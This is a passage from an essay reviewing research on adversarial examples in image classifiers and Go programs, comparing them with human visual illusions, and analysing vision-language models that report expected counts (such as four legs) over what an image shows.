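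Since the visible objects didn't match the labels, the network must have learned from the tiny alterations. These must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. Such patterns also help explain why an attack made for one network often fools another, since both networks have probably learned them.

But some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for alterations that fool one network while ten similar networks still give the right answer. His attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations, the network trained on them was right on only 2.5% of ordinary pictures, because it had learned to match the visible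 objects with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also showed that training can create fragility even when the data contain no brittle patterns. His task was to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand huge changes to these images. A network was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had trained until it fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost all test images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful patterns, and that fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that do come from such patterns.

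Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the bugs are by attacking one network and checking whether the altered picture also affected four others with the same design but different random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug if the other networks' outputs hardly changed. With changes of up to 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40% of successful attacks were bugs by their loosest cutoff. At the usual limit of 8/255, only 0.2% were, because standard attacks mostly exploit useful patterns once they can change the picture enough.

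A training method called sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly, reduced the 40% to 16%. It did not make the useful patterns harder to manipulate. Earlier researchers had found that the method gives some robustness to small changes in inputs without lowering ordinary accuracy, so developers may be able to remove many of the bugs without making their models less accurate.

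The useful patterns are better evidence for the fourth premise, but a useful pattern may not be indispensable, since it may only repeat what an object's shape already reveals. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe data for which standard training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. They also interpret adversarial training as imposing a prior over the features a network learns, and conclude that robust models will need human priors built in. On this view, networks are fragile because they lack a prior that people have, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from good priors.

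### The distance between classes

A conflict like the one in the artificial task requires classes that overlap or lie very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close the classes are in four standard image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Limits on attacks usually use the same measure.

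| Collection | Usual attack limit | Closest training pictures of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. A CIFAR-10 training picture that an attacker has changed by 0.031 is still at least 0.181 from every training picture of another class. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is always right, even after any change smaller than r. The theorem doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in that task overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

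The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find one in practice. The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every possible picture of a class, but a learner has only a sample of those pictures. The test based on measured distances is also rather easy to pass, because two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one colour value.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) assumes instead that some pictures have no certain label. A photograph that looks like a cat might show a dog from behind. Requiring one answer for all slightly altered versions of a picture makes the classes overlap more, which increases this uncertainty. Certified robust accuracy counts a picture only if a proof shows that no slight change to it would make the classifier wrong. The paper estimates that no classifier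 can exceed 67.49% on this measure on CIFAR-10. The best certified result it cites, from 2023, is 62.84%. But the limit depends on how much the classes overlap, which researchers have to estimate from a finite collection of pictures. Yang and colleagues found no overlap apart from the few exceptions.

Yang and colleagues blame training methods for much of the trade-off. One adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 44%. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. When added to one robust training method on pictures of house numbers, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The two could not both have improved if the network had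 already reached the limit of an unavoidable trade-off.

### More examples

The poor performance on new pictures suggests that networks need more data to become robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require much more data than ordinary accuracy. In their example, the two classes are round clouds whose centres are exact opposites. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a centre is 1 or −1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one labelled example and uses it as an estimate of its class's centre. The estimate is mostly noise in every coordinate, but when the learner compares it with a new input, the errors largely cancel across the 10,000 coordinates, and the learner classifies the input correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

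An attacker can prevent this cancellation by pushing every coordinate in the direction that moves the classifier toward the wrong answer, including coordinates where the learner's estimate is only noise. A change of about 0.25 per coordinate then brings a typical input to the decision boundary. If the learner averages 100 examples, the noise in its estimate falls to a tenth, and the attacker needs a change of almost 1. No classifier could do much better, because a change of 1 moves the centre of either class to the midpoint between them.

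In this model, with about as much noise as learning from one example allows, robustness takes a number of examples roughly proportional to

ε² × √d

where ε is the largest permitted change to each coordinate and d is the number of dimensions. Doubling the size of the attack therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, while 100 times as many dimensions requires 10 times as many. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning algorithm can do better.

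Robustness takes far fewer examples on some kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which every coordinate is either 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any small change, so one example can again be enough for both accuracy and robustness. Handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, which may be why researchers made more progress on robustness with them than with photographs.

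Even an ideal learner would make errors if it had too few examples, but collecting more would reduce those errors without lowering ordinary accuracy.

### Larger networks

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network may also need many more parameters to be robust than to fit its training data. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the training labels contain some noise and the network fits part of that noise, then L must be at least about

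√(n × d / p)

for n training examples, d dimensions and p parameters. With as many parameters as examples, L is at least about √d, so a small change to the input can have a large effect. Keeping L low takes about n × d parameters.

A smooth function hardly varies over most of a high-dimensional space, so a given smooth function matches one random label with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), and all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to match all the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

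Bubeck and Sellke apply this to ImageNet, which has about 14 million pictures with some 200,000 values each. Because real pictures vary in far fewer independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke lower the dimension by a couple of orders of magnitude and estimate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They call this kind of estimate highly speculative. It also remains largely untested, since robust ImageNet networks are still much smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them, the largest of which has 198 million parameters.

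The law need not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise, as Nakkiran's did after one pass through the data. The proof also assumes that the data spread out in a particular way, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that for other data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. But *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to the loss functions commonly used for classification. Even where the law holds, a network that meets its minimum size can still be fragile.

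### Where the trade-off stands

As of 2026, adversarial training still makes most networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and finds a substantial loss. On ImageNet, the robust models scored between 50% and 84% on ordinary pictures, while the best ordinary model in the comparison scored 94%. Nearly all the robust models had trained without extra data, so part of the gap may come from the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues describe. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a new defence and reports a modest loss, which it calls a common trade-off.

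*VanillaBench* includes an exception. When the attack limit applies to the total size of the change to a CIFAR-10 picture instead of the change to each colour value, some robust models are at least as accurate on ordinary pictures as the ordinary comparison model.

The table gives some individual results, including the CIFAR-10 record from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Crawford and colleagues used a single attack method, while the others used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four.

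| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal training (Crawford and colleagues) | 94.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same design, adversarial training (Crawford and colleagues) | 87.8% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, best of four networks (Reznik and colleagues) | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* has a robust accuracy of 64%, below the 2024 record. The benchmark is therefore more useful for measuring the trade-offs of robustness than for finding the highest robust accuracy possible.

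Later progress suggests that much of the early trade-off was avoidable. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues reported about 87% ordinary and 47% robust accuracy for a leading CIFAR-10 network. By 2024 both figures had risen considerably, partly because of larger networks and hundreds of millions of computer-generated training images. But the robust networks' ordinary accuracy was still about 6 percentage points below that of the best ordinary networks, which score above 99%.

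Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find out how far this approach can go. Their scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used, has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More parameters and more examples shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of that period's leading AI chips. Each step of adversarial training is expensive because the computer first has to search for a harmful change, which makes a step about nine times as costly as in normal training.

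People may not do much better than 90% on the same pictures. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some clearly showed something else. Without these 727, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the human estimate is 96.5%.

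Some of the errors in the standard scores therefore come from changes that alter what people see, which aren't adversarial examples. But the sample was very small, just three people from the same research team, and the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool a particular person might cause that person to make more errors. Even so, the gap of 17 percentage points between the network and people on the remaining pictures shows that the network's errors go well beyond pictures that people find ambiguous.

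### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is another test of whether greater capability removes such weaknesses. Go programs have been stronger than any human for years, and they train against opponents that try to beat them. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. Human amateurs can beat the attacking program.

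The attacker's best-known strategy is to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually encloses the ring and captures it, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The same strategy works against other strong programs, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on positions that contain such rings, training against a succession of new attackers, and using a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the ring strategy.

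Go players can see the whole position, so an ideal player with unlimited computing power would see that the ring is in danger. By the ideal-observer test, KataGo's mistake is therefore not an unavoidable result of having a good prior. It may still come from a rule of thumb that works in normal games and reduces calculation, since a real program has limited time for each move. But human players can learn to recognize the trap without becoming worse at the rest of the game, so strong play is unlikely to require this weakness.

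## Whether adversarial examples are like human illusions

People who look at the altered panda still see a panda, which is a problem for the third premise. If adversarial examples and illusions both come from sound expectations about the same visible world, an image that misleads a network should often mislead a person too.

### The crocodile conjecture

Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that people almost certainly have no adversarial examples. They use the formal definition, which requires that an attacker can take any picture the observer recognizes and, with a tiny change, make the observer see any other class chosen in advance. This is easy to do to a network. When they changed each colour value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled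 the bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on the change.

Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of this size could make a person see a crocodile. They say it would be disproved if people looked directly at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with only "banana" and "crocodile" to choose from, and chose "crocodile".

An invisible change to almost any photograph can make a model misclassify it, but known human illusions can't be created this way. In the Kanizsa triangle, for example, people see edges that nobody drew, but only because several notched discs are in exactly the right places.

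Wichmann and Geirhos trace the difference to the features that people and networks rely on. People recognize objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change to the pixels can't move an outline. Networks rely more on texture. Geirhos's team made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always classified them by outline, while networks trained on ImageNet classified them by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the network's design. The human preference for shape is probably an inductive bias, in which case people resist these attacks because their bias differs from the network's.

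One reason we don't know of adversarial examples for people may be that we lack the tools to find them. The usual attacks rely on calculating how each pixel affects the model's answer, and nobody can do that for a brain. We know only the illusions that people happened to notice or managed to design, and a systematic search might find many more.

### A search for illusions that work on people

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs*, ran such a search on a Bayesian model of vision instead of a brain. They explain the method with a thermometer. Summer highs in San Francisco average 70 degrees Fahrenheit with a standard deviation of 5, and an old thermometer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The prior has a variance of 25 and the noise a variance of 4, so an ideal observer moves 25/29 of the way from 70 to the reading.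 If the thermometer shows 100, the best estimate is 95.9. The search works in reverse and finds the reading that would make the observer believe it is 100 degrees, which is 104.8.

For vision, the program searches for a scene that the model will misjudge. One model estimates the colours of two kinds of pencil eraser under an unknown lamp. Under its prior, light is usually close to daylight and erasers can be any colour. The program calculates how a small change to the lamp or the erasers would affect the model's estimate, then repeatedly adjusts the scene to move that estimate further from the truth.

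Chandra and colleagues ran this search from 30 random starting points, picked six of the resulting scenes and showed them to 60 people, of whom 35 passed the attention checks. People reported similar colours for ordinary scenes, but their answers varied widely for the six illusions, as they do for "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a blue and black dress that about a third of viewers see as white and gold. The researchers had expected people to disagree rather than all make the same error, because people differ in what they assume about lighting and only those whose assumptions match the model's should get the colours wrong.

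The same method produced pictures of two tables that stand far apart but look stacked, and faces whose expression seems to change when the light comes from the opposite side. The researchers judged the results by eye and found about 10% of the faces compelling. Three of those also worked as 3D prints lit with a flashlight. Most of the other searches failed because the model handled unusual lighting better than people do, so the method missed scenes that would have fooled people.

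These results are good evidence that an attack on one observer can carry over to another with a similar prior. They don't test the crocodile conjecture, because the search could choose any scene the model allowed and did not have to stay close to a given picture. But they suggest a test for networks. If a network shares people's expectations, attacks on it should also work on people, even when the picture is clear and people have plenty of time to look.

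### Attacks on networks, tested on people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed their experiment to give the attack a good chance of working on people. They searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to fool another observer. They also gave each network an initial layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. They allowed changes of 32/255 per colour value, four times the usual limit for small pictures and large enough for people to notice. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that interrupt further processing, and chose between two related classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers added the same adversarial changes upside down, which degrades the picture about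 as much but has little effect on networks.

People chose the networks' wrong answer more often with the real pattern than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real pattern, in an experiment with the same design and number of people, and probably the same data. Even with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

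Part of this effect may not come from shared expectations, because a strong pattern can cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Wichmann and Geirhos add that people saw the images so briefly that they were right only about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also object that the classes were all closely related, so the experiment provides little evidence about classes as different as bananas and crocodiles.

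Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions show the same object, so the object can't guide the choice. The table includes the earlier experiment for comparison and gives the effects as 95% confidence intervals.

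| Comparison | People | Viewing time | Change per colour value | Effect in the networks' direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pattern or upside-down pattern | 38 | 63 or 71 ms | 32/255 | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Cat changed to be more or less cat-like | 389 | Unlimited | 2/255 to 16/255 | Bias of 3 to 5 points |
| Other object changed toward "cat", or with the mirrored pattern | 396 | Unlimited | 2/255 to 16/255 | Bias of 5 to 7 points |
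| Other object changed toward "cat" or toward "truck" | 389 | Unlimited | 2/255 to 16/255 | Bias of 5 to 7 points |

The bias grew with the size of the change and appeared for every class tested, so people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use. But the patterns only swayed people's choices between two nearly identical pictures, whereas they make a network misidentify the visible object. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that networks that rely more on shape are closer to human perception in this respect.

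Researchers also disagree about images that fool networks without looking natural, such as patterns of television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a network will give each image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this success to people making educated guesses from features such as colour and choosing from a short list of answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. Even reliable guesses would not show that people share the error, since someone can predict a network's mistake without making it.

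Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), researchers used such networks to find small image changes that strongly disrupted people's classifications or shifted them to a class chosen in advance. The changes stayed within a range that scientists had presumed to have no effect on people. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a case with a different defence, which combines a network's answers at several resolutions and layers. An attack within the usual limit of 8/255 changed the network's answer for one picture from "house" to "road" and for another from "sea" to "mountain". Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list, gave the same wrong answers. This is only an anecdote about two pictures, but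 it agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some successful attacks on their best network changed what people saw.

Brain recordings also show that parts of the visual system respond strongly to tiny, well-chosen changes in an image. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from small groups of neurons at the highest stage of object vision in the macaque brain. They fitted a network model to the recordings overnight, used it to help design nearly invisible changes to pictures, and showed the monkeys the changed pictures the next day. The changes typically shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations, although the model had predicted a larger shift. The researchers didn't measure what the monkeys saw, so the result doesn't show that any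 monkey mistook one object for another.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes tests on brain scans of people viewing natural scenes, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Tiny image changes revealed brain-like sensitivities in models built from robust networks, but not in those built from standard ones.

### Human illusions that networks reproduce

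Researchers have also shown networks the figures that fool people. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained six small networks to remove noise, blur or both from photographs. They tested the networks on figures in which identical patches look different to people because of their surroundings. The networks output images, so the researchers could check whether the patches still matched. In about 80% of cases, the simpler networks made the patches differ in brightness in the direction that people see.

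We would expect this if such illusions are by-products of adapting to natural images. However, a 17-layer network for removing noise reproduced only two of the five brightness illusions, both very weakly. The illusions therefore don't seem necessary for doing the task well, and may come partly from the limits of small networks. Even the small networks differed from people when Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared them more precisely, using a colour-matching test designed for people.

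*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews other examples, including image classifiers that show brightness and size illusions although they learned only to recognize objects. But it lists sensitivity to tiny pixel changes among the illusions unique to AI.

A classifier learns which label goes with an image but doesn't have to learn which images are likely. Image generators come closer to having a prior over images in the sense used for human vision. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested 25 image and video generators on the Thatcher effect, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph makes a face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole face is also upside down.

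These generators learn by reconstructing images from noise, and their prediction error is a rough measure of how improbable an image is given their training. Fukiage measured how much altering a face raised this error and compared that with how much it lowered people's ratings of naturalness. On a common scale, the effect on people was 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for upside-down ones. For the five generators that best matched human judgments, the median effects were 2.44 and 0.91. Across individual pairs of pictures, the correlation with human ratings reached 0.84.

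Fukiage also tested scenes with physically impossible lighting, where the correlation reached 0.64. A misplaced shadow under a teapot lowered people's ratings and raised the generators' errors. Both effects were smaller when the object had a less distinctive outline. But a reflection of slightly the wrong colour lowered people's ratings sharply and had a much weaker effect on the generators' errors.

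Networks can therefore acquire some human-like expectations just by learning what images look like. But the match depends on comparing two versions of the same scene, because the generators' errors on single images had little correlation with how unnatural people found those images. Fukiage also didn't attack the generators, so a network might share these expectations and still be easy to fool.

### How many images a network accepts as a cat

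Salvatore and colleagues looked beyond natural pictures and asked which images a network confidently assigns to a class. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class "cat" a probability of more than 90%. After doing this many times, they measured in how many independent directions the resulting images vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

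Each λ is the variance in one independent direction. If a set of points varies equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2. If the two variances are instead 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one line.

The images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, while real photographs of the class varied in about 10. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs. The gap is wider for larger pictures, where a standard network's classes covered more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

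The researchers think adversarial examples exist because the images that a network accepts as one class form a region that extends in too many dimensions. Suppose the region for cats extends in d of D dimensions. The other D − d dimensions contribute about (D − d)/6 to its squared distance from a random image, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. With D = 3,072, that is 509 for a region of 20 dimensions and 2 for one of 3,060. The rest of the squared distance depends on how wide the region is in its d dimensions. In a simulation with plausible widths, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region grew to fill every dimension. If the cat region is this close to every image, a small change can turn a picture of a dog into an image that the network accepts as a cat.

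If this account is right, more robust networks should have classes with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks for CIFAR-10 and found a clear trend in that direction, although nobody had trained them to reduce the number of dimensions. Random images were also further from classes with fewer dimensions. The classes of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, many times more than the photographs have. For most networks, the images they accepted looked like noise to people. Recognizable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of highly robust networks. In one network, these were a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with about 80 to 140 dimensions. In another, they were a dog and a horse, from classes with about 300.

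The comparison probably overstates the difference between networks and people. The search begins with noise, which already varies in every dimension. If a tiny change reaches 90% confidence, the resulting images are still mostly noise and keep nearly all its dimensions. The high dimension and the short distance are then partly the same finding, so their correlation is less surprising. People can also recognize a cat in a drawing or a grainy picture, so photographs are only some of the images they would accept as cats. Still, people don't see cats in random noise, while a standard network will classify it as a cat with high confidence after a small adjustment.

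### Images that set robust networks against each other

Adversarial training shrinks these regions, so it might also bring a network's categories closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust networks. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks would confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. The generator kept the pictures somewhat like real objects. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with no time limit. Ten people judged each picture.

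The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85% to 87% of the time. The networks matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make them disagree with another network. The result was much the same when people were certain of their answer or when all ten participants agreed.

The design guarantees an average of about 50%, because the two networks being compared always give opposite answers and each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. A single network could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the networks, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment therefore found that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others.

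A fairer measure of overall agreement comes from 17 other robust networks, which the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures. On average these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share a common set of nonhuman expectations. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often.

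The pictures are new images rather than slightly altered photographs, so instead of the crocodile conjecture they test what happens when an image is unlike anything in the training data. A learner's biases should matter most for such images. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training doesn't teach a network how to handle them, because it covers only small changes to natural images. They suggest trying classifiers that also learn what images of each class look like, since earlier research found that such classifiers match people better. They also acknowledge that people may have their own weak points, which are hard to find because researchers can't design an attack for one person's brain.

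### What a shared prior would predict

If networks and people had the same prior, they should agree about unfamiliar images as often as people agree with one another. Guessing would give 50% agreement on Reznik and colleagues' pictures. The 17 networks agreed with people 17 percentage points more often than that, and people agreed with one another 31 points more often, so the networks reached a little over half of what a shared prior would predict. Network attacks also affect people much less than they affect networks. They bias people with unlimited viewing time by 3 to 7 points, while the same kind of attack often succeeds nearly every time on networks.

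Adversarial examples are less like illusions in the conditions under which errors occur. The speed illusion shrinks as contrast rises, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks on networks get easier at higher resolution, even though the picture then contains more evidence. An expectation as strong as the one behind the hollow-mask illusion could override that evidence, but nobody has identified one that would make a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

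A defender of the third premise could reply that a network needs only a sound prior, which may differ from ours. The useful but brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs support this reply, and the experiments with pairs of photographs suggest that people are slightly sensitive to some of them. An error that exploits such a pattern could result from applying a sound expectation to an input designed to violate it. The reply doesn't work for the attacks that Nakkiran found, which contain no useful pattern, or for the noise that a standard network confidently classifies. Small changes can make such a network label the same noise as a cat or as a truck, and no regularity in real pictures of cats and trucks would justify either label.

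## When models report what they expect instead of what an image shows

Newer models also make errors where the expectation is easy to identify. When a picture shows a dog with five legs, a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, will often say it has four. The picture is a prior-conflicting input rather than an adversarial example, because anyone can see the fifth leg and nobody searched for the worst change to the pixels. Errors on such inputs are the best visual evidence for the third premise, that a sound expectation misleads the model.

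### Familiar things with one part changed

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of well-known things with one feature changed. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, took a piece off a chessboard set up for a new game and removed a row from a Sudoku grid. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs, stripes, pieces or rows.

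All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17% accuracy, and on the animals 2%. About 76% of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest.

The researchers also altered six classic optical illusions. In one, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and in the altered version the two really are unequal. The models were right about 78% of the original figures but only 24% of the altered ones. While people misjudge the original because of how it looks, most of the models misjudged the altered version because they gave the textbook answer, that the two circles are equal.

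Expectations can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a rule, except in one cell. Because the grids were new, no model could have memorized them. Even so, the models counted the marks in that one cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

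Later models also make these errors. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images that differ in the number of one visible part, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three. They asked 16 models to choose the right number from four options. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

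People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although they saw each image for only a few seconds. These figures somewhat overstate individual accuracy, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But the task is easy for individuals too. Vo and colleagues found that people count animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

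In CounterCount, 77% of the models' wrong answers on the altered images were the usual number. Some of these may be ordinary miscounts that happened to match it. The models chose the usual number 39% of the time and each of the other two wrong options about 5.7% of the time. If miscounting alone would produce each of the three wrong answers equally often, expectation accounts for about 33 of the 39 percentage points, or about two thirds of all the models' errors on these images.

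### When "four" is the right answer

Whether "four" is a bad answer depends on how common five-legged dogs are. Suppose 1 in 10,000 dogs in pictures has five legs, and the model's visual evidence favours five by 99 to 1. The prior favours four by 9,999 to 1, so the posterior favours four by 101 to 1, and "four" is the better answer, with a probability of about 99%. If half the pictures are altered to show five legs, the prior is even, and the same evidence makes "five" 99% probable.

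In the first case, the error comes from a good prior, which prevents more errors than it causes. A million dog pictures would include 100 five-legged dogs. If the visual evidence points to the wrong number 1% of the time, it points to five for 99 of these dogs, but also for 9,999 ordinary ones. A model that always followed the visual evidence would correct 99 errors and make 9,999 new ones.

| Share of dogs with five legs | Visual evidence for five | Probability of four |
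|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1% |

If the visual evidence favors five legs over four by 99 to 1, "five" is the better answer as long as more than 1% of the people who ask how many legs a dog has are looking at a five-legged dog. The question itself makes a five-legged dog more likely, because people rarely ask it about an ordinary one.

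There are three possible faults behind a wrong "four":

- *A wrong prior.* The model treats altered pictures as much rarer than they are in its current situation.
- *Weak visual evidence.* The model can't distinguish five legs from four reliably enough to overrule a sound prior.
- *Good evidence with too little weight.* Suppose the evidence favours five by a million to one, but the model treats it as only 1,000 to 1. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the model gives "four" a probability of 91%, when it should be 1%.

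An ideal observer with the same prior and evidence would make the first two kinds of error, but not the third. Weak evidence is a borderline case because the answer depends on what counts as the evidence. If it is the picture itself, an ideal observer would see the fifth leg as clearly as people do. It would share the model's error only if it had to work from the model's blurred version of the picture.

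### Which fault the experiments point to

Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%, which suggests that a wrong prior is not the whole problem. If it were, the warning should have fixed most of the errors. An ideal observer whose evidence favored the altered count by 99 to 1 would correct nearly all its answers once it believed that more than 1 in 100 pictures was altered. However, the models may not have adjusted their expectations much in response to the warning. Vo and colleagues got similarly small gains when they told models to rely only on the image (1.9 points) or to double-check their answers (2.7 points).

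To find out how good the visual evidence is, Vo and colleagues examined a small model called LLaVA-OneVision. One part of it turns an image into numbers, and a language model uses these numbers to write an answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from the numbers whether an animal had four or five legs. The probe was right 95% of the time, but the full model was right only 50%, the same as guessing, because it answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged animals.

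The numbers therefore contain information that the full model doesn't use, but this alone doesn't make "four" an unreasonable answer. A probe that is right 95% of the time gives evidence of about 20 to 1, far too weak to overcome a prior of 9,999 to 1. The probe did well because about half of its test pictures showed five legs.

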